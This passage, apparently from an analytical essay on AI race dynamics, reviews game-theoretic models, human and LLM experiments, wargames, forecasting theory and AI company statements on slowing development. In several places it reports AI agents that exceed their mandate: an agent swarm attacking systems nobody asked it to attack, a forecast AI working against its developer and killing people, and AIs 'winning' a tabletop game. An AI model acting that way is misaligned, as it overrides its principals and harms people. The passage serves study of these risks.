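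Restraint can withstand more secrecy when the danger is greater. With the same figures as before, a hazard of 0.11 is just enough to make joint pacing worthwhile, and pacing can be sustained only if the lag is no more than about four months. At a hazard of 0.15, it can be sustained with a lag of up to about 22 months. At 0.25 or above, it can be sustained with any lag, because a firm would not want to race even in secret. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, could shorten the lag by tracking internal development. This would make restraint possible in more cases but would not guarantee it, since joint racing remains an equilibrium whatever the lag.

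*Racing to Ruin* shows that partial transparency can be worse than very little transparency. In its model, a firm that stops developing stops for good. If each of the two firms immediately sees when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, neither will develop past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows that the other will see this and stop too. But if firms learn too slowly that the other has stopped, it can also be an equilibrium for both to race until disaster strikes.

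Each firm may also suspect that the other will never stop. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard is 1 per unit of time, which we can take to be a year. If each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop at all, stopping is worth considering, but only because the danger is so extreme.

- If news of a stop takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average, both firms stopping immediately is an equilibrium, although racing forever is one too.
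- If it takes between about 7 and 28 months, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Each firm would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops.
- If it takes less than about 7 months, stopping first becomes worth the gamble, because a willing rival will soon follow.

The result suggests that not every improvement in monitoring helps, but it may not apply to AI companies, which can restart after a pause. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument depends on firms stopping permanently, and that firms able to resume could restrain each other by threatening to resume.

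Sharing research has a different effect from revealing who is ahead. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research, which would advance everyone's models. Gan accepts that in practice labs publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too. The model covers only the danger of AI escaping its developers' control, not deliberate misuse, which is the British AI Security Institute's main worry about open-weight models. Publishing everything looks much less attractive when misuse is included.

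Companies that agree to slow down need to know whether their rivals are keeping the agreement. An inspector could report that a company has stayed within the agreed limit without revealing how close it is to overtaking a rival. This would give the firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* much of the information they need, while avoiding some of the danger that Armstrong and colleagues found when teams learn that they are nearly level.

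### What the models leave out

Both firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* correctly estimate how dangerous AI is. If the true hazard were 0.15 but one firm believed it was 0.05, that firm would race, and as in the simpler games, that could be enough to make the other race too. The never-stopping firm in *Racing to Ruin* roughly represents a firm that underestimates the hazard, but it cannot learn from evidence, whereas a real company might.

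The firms also count only their own lost profits. They will race at a "low" hazard of 0.05 a year, which amounts to a 39% chance of disaster over ten years. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about the harm to everyone else. Firms may not care enough, so a race can be stable at a level of risk that the public would not accept.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but governments want security and influence as well as income, and some care a great deal about who wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* directly models when states will deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not deploy the technology unless it catches up with the leader. So a follower does not always take the greatest risks,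 although a bitter rivalry could change that.

Restraint is more fragile with more than two firms because the risk depends on the leading firm. Two firms that slow down together achieve little if a third overtakes them. The argument in *Racing to Ruin* that firms will stop at a certain point extends to any number of firms, if they can all see each other stop. But Fudenberg and Koh suspect the argument would be weaker if firms just behind the frontier also added to the danger. Each firm that stopped would then make the race a little safer for the others, which might encourage them to continue for longer.

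Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. Some safety research needs the latest models to study, so it could slow down if the firms did. If the threshold rose at 0.5 a year while the firms raced but only 0.2 a year while they paced, joint pacing would be worth 1/(0.3 − 0.2 × 0.2), or about 3.8, less than the 4 they get from racing at a hazard of 0.15. The firms would then do better by racing, even though AI was just as dangerous. But if they moved researchers and chips from capability to safety work while they paced, the threshold might rise at 0.7, and pacing would be worth about 6.3. Gan lets the productivity of safety research change as AI becomes more capable in his general model, but holds it constant in his calculations.

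## How people and AI models behave in simulated races

In the formal models, each company works out which choice benefits it most and makes it. Researchers have tested this assumption by having people, and later AI models, play a simple AI race for points. Others have run tabletop exercises in which officials and experts act out a race or a crisis caused by AI.

### A race for small prizes

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and told each to run a company racing for technological supremacy. Each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points. Each player got 2 points if both chose Unsafe and 1 if both chose Safe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the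 Safe player got 0.6. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, and averaged nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Choosing Unsafe created a risk that the winner would suffer a setback at the end and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything. Tied players faced the same kind of risk, but a player who lost the race faced none.

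This table gives a player's expected points when both players make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Only you unsafe | Only the rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

With a maximum risk of 10%, Unsafe is dominant and players do slightly better if both choose it than if both choose Safe, so the game is Deadlock. The other two versions look like stag hunts, but safety is harder to sustain because players can switch between rounds. In a nine-round race against someone who is always safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize. Even in the 90% version, this carries only a 10% risk and is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe. Mutual safety is therefore stable only if each player expects the other to retaliate.

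### What people did

The 340 people who finished the experiment chose Unsafe often, whatever the risk. After the first round, they chose it 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but they did not. A separate test of how much each person liked to gamble also failed to predict who would choose Unsafe.

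The higher figure at 10% is weak evidence that people respond to risk. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups. Once the researchers controlled for nationality and other personal characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

This is very different from what the theory predicts. In Fernández Domingos and Han's model, where players tend to copy whichever strategy earns most, nearly everyone acts unsafely at 60% and almost nobody does at 90%. The model comes close to the human results only when the researchers add a lot of random behaviour.

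People responded more clearly to each other's choices. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time. A second analysis, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others, finds a much smaller effect that narrowly misses statistical significance. But players were paired at random, so the recklessness they shared may have come partly from copying each other.

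Falling behind had a weaker effect than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player who was one step further behind had odds of choosing Unsafe about a third higher, enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%. A player gains one step by choosing Unsafe for two rounds while the other chooses Safe. The result is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate points slightly the other way, with leaders more likely to choose it again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so someone needs to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them.

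Players' tendency to copy each other fits the theory better than their response to risk does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race once the other does, and people in the experiment tended to answer Unsafe with Unsafe. The same tendency can also turn a single unsafe choice into a race that neither player wanted.

### Risk to oneself and risk to everyone

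In the experiment, a player could avoid the danger by losing. Suppose one player in the 90% version is always unsafe, and the other starts safe and then copies the first. After nine rounds, the copier is half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points, while the winner can expect only 11.8.

In a race that could end in catastrophe for everyone, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, losing would not protect developers the way it protects players in the experiment. The experiment therefore gives players a selfish reason to hold back that real developers may not have, so it could understate how hard developers would race. It could also overstate how hard they would race, because some people who would gamble with their own £2 would be more careful with other people's lives. The players also could not talk, sign an agreement or inspect each other's work. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding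 ways to do these things in later experiments, which would be more useful for policy than another test of the basic game.

### The same race played by AI models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in the game, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe least often, at 17% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano 54%, close to the 56% for humans. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

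These averages hide very different responses to risk. The table shows how often five of the models chose Unsafe at each level, with the human figures (which leave out the first round) for comparison:

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
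| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

Claude Opus 5 was the most extreme, choosing Unsafe almost every time at 10% and almost never at 90%. Its average of 33% implies that it almost never chose Unsafe at 60% either. These choices give the best results if both players do the same thing throughout. A player has some reason to expect that when facing its own copy, but a company facing a rival does not.

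People varied much more than the models did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns, and the human players showed all of them. Every run of Claude Opus 5 fell into two of the patterns, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's runs fell into three. Part of this difference comes from the study's design, because 60 runs of one model are more like one person playing 60 times than 60 people playing once. But if many companies took advice from the same model, their behavior might really be this uniform.

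The models also differed in whether they copied their opponent's last move. In a statistical analysis, that move was the best predictor of the next choice for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, but it was almost useless for predicting GPT-5-nano's. A threat to answer racing with racing would not deter a player like GPT-5-nano.

Instructions could matter more than the choice of model. Pham and colleagues varied how models' instructions described their company's executive, using six levels that ranged from cautious to risk-loving. Moving from the most cautious level to the least raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An AI model's recklessness in this game may therefore depend more on what its user asked for than on any fixed tendency of its own.

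Formal models such as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' predict that companies race harder when there are more of them. Pham and colleagues simulated races among three, four and five companies, but only with the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of companies, but adding a company also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so this is weak evidence against the theory.

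It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main test of understanding on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Larger models would probably do better, but a model can give a sensible-looking answer without following the race.

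Other games give some reason to worry about letting AI models make strategic decisions. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) had models play a security dilemma, in which a side might attack just because it fears that the other will. In each period, the players could attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. War often broke out early. In the basic version, one side attacked alone in about half of the wars, and both attacked at once in the rest. Some models wrote that they were striking first as a precaution. Cooperation in a stag hunt fails in the same way when trust is low.

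*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. The study's figures may not hold for current models, but Pham and colleagues found that framing still mattered in 2026.

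### Acting out a race

*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop game in which teams play the United States, China and AI developers such as Microsoft and Baidu. Unlike players in the laboratory game, they can negotiate, threaten each other and invent new policies. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. Races often destabilised the simulated world. Players reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

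TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The moderator decided on this effect, so the game is better evidence about whether people would ban exports than about whether a ban would make an invasion more likely.

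Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) took the project as confirming fears that runaway competition will lead to reckless use of unsafe technology. That claim is stronger than the games can support. The facilitators' experience shows which patterns recur, but it can't reliably show how often real governments would race. Players who expect governments to race will probably play them that way, and most players have already heard that AI is a race.

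In one run of a similar exercise from the AI Futures Project, the organisers made the American government unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause, and humans kept control. In another run, China was the competent and worried government, but it had less leverage over the other players, and the AIs won. Two games are weak evidence, but they suggest that cooperation may depend on whether the government that fears AI also has leverage over the others.

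### Exercises with officials

The newer exercises involve more people who might have to make these decisions. According to Girven, RAND ran 52 sessions in about a year, using nine crisis scenarios involving AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a typical session, in which participants advise the American government and someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten sessions about a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants, including senior officials.

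All the participants in these sessions are on the same side, so the sessions cannot show whether rivals would cooperate. They are more useful for showing what a government would need before it could cooperate. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack, and participants badly needed to find out who or what was responsible. The same uncertainty could wreck an agreement between states, because a government that mistook a rogue AI for a rival's weapon might conclude that the rival had cheated.

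*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers whose government had publicly funded an AI model that criminals were now using for cyberattacks. Acting against the developer meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. The officials also had to rely on the developer's account of the risks, because they had no independent way to test the model.

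The second half introduced an open-weight competitor that was just as capable and had few safeguards, so restraining the first developer would no longer have helped much. The organisers wrote this into the scenario, so it is not a finding. The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and international negotiations moved too slowly to help. They wanted governments to agree in advance on what counts as a crisis and to have international arrangements that could start working quickly. A plan to slow AI development only after a serious incident would probably run into the same delays.

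## Predicting the course of AI instead of prescribing it

People who write about AI policy usually recommend a course of action. A few first work out what companies and governments will probably do, and then ask what anyone should do about it.

There are good reasons to forecast the course of AI before giving advice about it. A forecast such as "The leading companies will not slow down before 2028" can be true and useful even if nobody is in charge of AI development, whereas advice to humanity needs someone who can act on it. Forecasts can also save effort. Campaigners who spend ten years failing to persuade companies to give up their most profitable product could have spent that time on a safety measure the companies would have accepted. Forecasting also helps people find out where they have influence. Someone who thinks competition will lead to advanced AI but won't determine who controls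 it has a reason to work on the question of control.

A high chance of failure is not enough to show that an effort is wasted. A campaign with a 2% chance of winning something worth 100 has an expected value of 2, while a campaign with an even chance of winning something worth 3 has an expected value of 1.5. It also matters whether a forecaster means that something will happen if nobody tries to prevent it, or that it will happen even if people do try.

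### Forecasters who put advice second

The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) goes further than almost any other work in predicting the course of AI instead of prescribing it. An "em" is a computer emulation made from a detailed scan of a particular human brain. Hanson assumes that ems will arrive before any other AI that matches people, and uses standard economics to work out what would follow. Copying an em is cheap, so employers copy a small number of exceptionally productive people, and wages fall to roughly the cost of running the hardware. The economy doubles every month or so. Hanson tries to predict what would happen if no one made a great effort to prevent it, because judging a policy requires knowing what it would change.

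Ten years later, nobody has emulated a human brain, while AI models trained on text already do much of the work Hanson described ems doing. His reasoning about wages may still apply to these models, since they are also cheap to copy. But much of the book describes how ems would live, which depends on ems being copies of humans.

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed a method that assumes much less, called "nearcasting". He tries to answer strategic questions about AI powerful enough to transform the world by supposing that it arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. In one post, he imagines that a company called Magma expects to build such AI within a year. Magma has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar, and Karnofsky asks what it should do with that time. In another post, he adds an international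 agency that monitors AI projects.

A nearcast contains advice for a particular actor in its forecast. It is also easy to revise as the world changes. For example, Magma's assumed lead now looks generous, since by Raschka's measure the best open-weight model was only three months behind the frontier in December 2026. The method's weakness is that it assumes, without argument, that AI will come soon, so it is little help to anyone planning for AI that arrives in 2040.

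Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published the best-known forecast of this kind, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company automates its own research and then finds signs that its best AI is working against it. In one ending, the company carries on because China is close behind, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and goes back to a model it can understand, and a small committee ends up controlling extremely powerful AI. The five forecasters drew on trend extrapolation, wargames and comments from experts, according to the summary Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

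Kokotajlo and colleagues insist that neither ending is a recommendation and that their goal is accuracy. In a footnote, they mention people who mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. They deny doing this and add that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass".

Kokotajlo had already forecast the next five years of AI in 2021, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* finds that he got most of it right. (Alexander, who writes that blog, is Kokotajlo's co-author.) The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, earlier than the mid-2024 date he had predicted, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025. The wave of AI propaganda he expected did not arrive.

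The group has since moved its dates both earlier and later. One milestone it forecasts is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, only three months after the group had published its previous model. Later in 2026 the group estimated that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. It also said that its dates assume companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so the forecasts do not address the political question of whether anyone will hold back.

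### How a published forecast changes what it forecasts

AI companies and governments read forecasts about themselves and each other, and may act differently as a result. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and the social scientist Herbert Simon, asked whether a published forecast could stay correct after people reacted to it. Simon was thinking of election polls, which lead some voters to back the expected winner and others to back the underdog.

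Suppose a forecaster publishes a prediction that a share *p* of AI companies will shorten their safety tests next year, and that the share that do so after reading it is F(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.5*p*. A fifth of the companies would shorten their tests regardless of the forecast, and more do so as they expect more of their rivals to do the same.

| Published forecast | What then happens |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
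| 20% | 30% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% |

Only the forecast of 40% comes true, because 0.4 is the only solution of *p* = 0.2 + 0.5*p*. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. If a forecaster correctly calculated that 20% of companies would shorten their tests without a published forecast, publishing that figure would make it wrong.

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that at least one such forecast exists whenever people's reactions change smoothly with the published number. The share of companies must lie between 0% and 100%, so the result can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%. If the result never jumps as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal at some point.

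Reactions to a forecast sometimes change abruptly at a threshold. For example, a government might pass an emergency law only if a trusted forecaster puts the chance of a serious AI accident at 50% or more. If any forecast at or above 50% would trigger the law and cut the chance to 10%, and any lower forecast would leave it at 60%, no published number can be correct. A forecaster who cares about preventing the accident should publish 60% and accept looking like an alarmist afterwards.

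A different difficulty arises when restraint pays only if others are expected to show it too. In the version of Carlsmith's example with two evenly placed countries, each does better by waiting if it thinks there is more than about a 46% chance that the other will wait. Suppose both countries simply adopt whatever chance a respected forecaster publishes. If the forecaster publishes 30%, both rush. If the forecaster publishes 60%, both wait. "They will race" and "they will wait" are both correct forecasts once both countries believe them. (At exactly 46% the countries are indifferent, and the slightest doubt would tip them one way or the other.)

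When either of two forecasts would prove accurate if published, a forecaster can't use accuracy to choose between them. A forecaster who knows this and publishes "they will race" has in effect chosen the race. Forecasting can't replace the question of what should be done here, because making the forecast requires answering that question.

A forecast has less power to make itself true than it may seem. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, the forecast "they will wait" would be false no matter how many people believed it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, racing and pacing are both equilibria only when the danger is in a middle range, so a forecast could determine which one happens only in that range. Governments also don't believe a forecast just because it is published, and each would have to think that its rival believed it too.

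### Talk of a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that repeatedly describing AI development as a race is dangerous, separately from the dangers of an actual race and of somebody winning one. Even if nobody is racing yet, such talk can help start a race by making developers feel that they have no time for safety and making officials see cooperation with a rival as a concession. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended that researchers and officials talk about AI in other terms, such as a shared effort for everyone's benefit.

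The American "missile gap" is a precedent. In the late 1950s, politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead, but it still went on to build about a thousand such missiles, and the Soviet Union followed with its own build-up.

Fisher and Severini argue that belief in transformative AI can itself encourage racing, so an enthusiastic forecast about the technology may have some of the same effect even if it doesn't mention a rival.

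None of this shows how much the choice of words matters. Executives talk about a race partly because they are already in one, and they would still have competitors if they stopped using the word. Avoiding it could also mislead people if a rival really were racing. It seems better to specify who is racing and for what, since competing to sell the best models differs from trying to reach superintelligence first.

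Optimistic forecasts may influence people in the same way. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist: "I expect and hope for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace". His hope commits nobody to anything, but his expectation could matter more. Companies that want to slow down together need to expect their rivals to slow down too, and Pachocki helps decide what one of the main companies does.

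### Predicting one's own choice

Pachocki is partly predicting the behaviour of his own employer. Some philosophers think people can't predict their own actions while still deciding what to do. Isaac Levi put it as "deliberation crowds out prediction", and Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a sound model of a decision must not include the decision-maker's own probabilities for the available actions.

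One argument for this concerns betting. If I think something has a 30% chance of happening, I should be willing to bet on it at matching odds. But if someone offers me a generous bet that I will take the train tomorrow, I can accept it and then take the train to win the money. Accepting the bet shows that I want the money, but not how likely I thought I was to take the train. Levi also argued that if I'm already certain I won't take the train, taking it is no longer one of my options.

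Alan Hájek replies in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) that bets are a bad way to measure a belief when the bet itself would change the facts, but that this doesn't show there is no belief to measure. Someone who has ordered the same dish at a restaurant for years can be 95% sure of ordering it again while still reading the menu. The waiter can predict the order from past visits, and so can the customer, who remembers them too.

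Hájek seems right that people can predict their own choices while still deliberating, but Levi and Spohn are right to keep those predictions out of the reasons for a choice. If a board reasons that it ought to release a model in March because it probably will, it has not yet considered whether to release it. The exception is a board that expects to give in to its investors later, which has good reason to predict this and commit itself in advance, treating its future self much as it would treat another company.

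For a group agent such as a company, the argument works much as it does for a person. A director can predict the other directors' votes without difficulty, and only the director's own vote raises the problem. The AI industry and humanity are not agents and do not deliberate, so no deliberation crowds out predictions about them. But a member who predicts what its group will do is also predicting its own part. This hardly matters for one person among eight billion, but when a group has only a handful of members, as with frontier developers, each member's own conduct is a large part of what it is predicting, and its rivals will respond to that conduct. When the head of such a company says that the industry will not slow down, it is sensible to treat this as a statement of intent as well as a forecast.

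### Forecasts on the record

Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, made such a forecast in his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, calling the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company didn't build it, others would nearly as fast. He added that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and nobody had a way to enforce an agreement with them. He allowed for a "slight moderation", in which democracies could deny their rivals chips and chipmaking machines, gain a few years' lead, and use part of it to build AI more carefully.

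The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read this as a commitment to race because others would go ahead regardless. Near the start of his own essay, Amodei had called the idea that AI will inevitably destroy humanity "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The belief that nobody can slow AI down could also be self-fulfilling, especially when the head of a leading developer expresses it.

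Amodei's company, Anthropic, soon began to move away from this position. In April, it revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for almost twenty years, as Axios reported. In June, the company wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In July, Amodei signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, as Fortune reported.

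In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman and Musk endorsed the call the same day. Both the support for the call and the suspicion of it had a commercial side, since Musk sells Anthropic data-centre capacity and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that Amodei was trying to concentrate power in his own company.

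Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He also told CBS News that he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). In January he had already thought that AI better than people at everything might be only a year or two away, so he underestimated the pace despite expecting faster progress than most people did.

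Both reasons concern the danger, whereas the January forecast rested on what rivals would do. The danger affects what rivals do, because a greater danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Anyone who predicts that companies will never hold back is therefore also predicting that they will never be frightened enough to do so. But Amodei's strongest argument in January was the lack of a way to enforce an agreement with China, and a greater danger does not by itself provide one. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", while maintaining that developers needed to slow down.

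The January forecast may still be right, because calling for a slowdown doesn't bring one about, and a person can consistently call for something unlikely. The slowdown Amodei wanted in September was also fairly mild, since he expected progress to still seem fast. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company's most concrete offer so far, which is to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Over six generations of models, that would add up to 84 days. Häggström compares this to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving near a cliff in thick fog.

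The main problem with the January forecast is that nobody can score it, because it gives no date or probability and "substantially" could mean almost anything. A better forecast would be "there is a 10% chance that the three largest American developers will each hold back a finished model for three months, under a common agreement, by the end of 2027". Forecasters often score such statements by squaring the difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the companies did hold back their models, a forecast of 10% would score 0.81 and a forecast of 60% would score 0.16. If they didn't, the scores would be 0.01 and 0.36. One result proves little, but scores over many forecasts would show whose expectations about AI companies deserve trust.

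Careful forecasters' timelines for the technology itself still differ by a decade or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, though earlier in the year he had put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Erdil is one of the three Mechanize founders who wrote that the future of AI is already written, so even someone who thinks the outcome is fixed can still expect it to take a long time.

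Some of this gap exists because the forecasts use different milestones, and automating every job requires more than matching experts at research. The gap still matters for policy. If Patel is right, only measures that can work within two or three years are of much use, whereas Erdil's forecast may leave time to negotiate a treaty and build the means of verifying compliance. But Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029, so even a government that fully accepted his forecast would have to prepare for something like Patel's.

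### Forecasts that begin with "if"

An actor deciding what to do needs to know what will happen under each option. Suppose a company is considering whether to delay a model for six months, and the chance of a disaster is 5% if the company and its rival both delay, 9% if only one does, and 10% if neither does. The company would delay if doing so lowered the chance of a disaster by at least two percentage points. If it doesn't delay, there is a 10% chance that the rival will.

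| Chance that the rival delays if the company does | Risk if the company delays | Risk if it does not | Reduction | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.6% | 9.9% | 1.3 points | go ahead |
| 40% | 7.4% | 9.9% | 2.5 points | delay |

The forecast "the rival will probably race" is correct in both rows, whether or not the company delays. But the company should delay in only one of them, because the right choice depends on how much the rival's behaviour depends on the company's, which an unconditional forecast leaves out.

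Conditional forecasts also avoid the puzzle about predicting one's own choice. The company in the second row needs only the figures of 40% and 10%. To give it a single figure for the rival, a forecaster would first have to guess what the company would do. If the forecaster gave the company an even chance of delaying, the figure would be 25%, which wouldn't help the company decide. Spohn's model of decisions likewise assigns probabilities to what follows from each action, but not to the actions themselves.

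The useful parts of existing forecasts are often conditional already. The two endings of *AI 2027* are a rough example. Amodei's claim that others would build powerful AI nearly as fast if one company stopped is more useful to a company than his claim that slowing down is untenable, because the company can ask how long the delay would be. Stopping alone would gain almost nothing if the delay were three weeks, but it might gain a good deal if the delay were eight months. His plan to gain time through chip controls also depends on a conditional forecast, that authoritarian countries would fall a few years behind if they could not buy the chips.

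Conditional forecasts are hard to test because only one of the conditions comes about. If a company goes ahead, nobody learns how its rival would have responded to a delay. Hanson has proposed betting markets for such questions. Under his system, "futarchy", voters would decide what they want and speculators would bet on which policies would achieve it. If a government did not adopt a policy, the market would refund the bets that depended on it. Speculators would then have a reason to be accurate about each option, even though they would see the results of only the one the government chose.

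Even an accurate conditional forecast can be misleading if two actors respond to the same news. A company is most likely to delay a model after an alarming accident, and the same accident would make its rival more likely to delay too. Forecasters could then correctly say that the rival will probably delay if the company does, although the company's decision has no effect on the rival. A company that relied on this forecast and delayed in a year without such an accident would be waiting alone. It could get better evidence by asking the rival how it would respond to a delay, or by announcing a short delay for a date set before anyone could know what the news would be, and watching what the rival does.

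## What one company, employee or state should do when others will not cooperate

A company may ask its rivals to slow down and learn that they will not, whatever it does. It then has to decide how to act alone. The right decision depends partly on how the company itself will behave later. Philosophers have studied this problem using a story about a book review.

### Professor Procrastinate

In 1986 Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagined an editor inviting Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person to do it and has the time. It would be best if he accepted and then wrote the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, although nothing prevents him. That would be the worst outcome, because the book might get no review. Jackson and Pargetter asked whether he should accept.

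The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), which credits the original version of the case to Holly Smith, describes two main answers. According to *actualism*, Procrastinate ought to decline, because the outcome would be better if he declined than if he accepted. According to *possibilism*, he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best series of actions he can perform.

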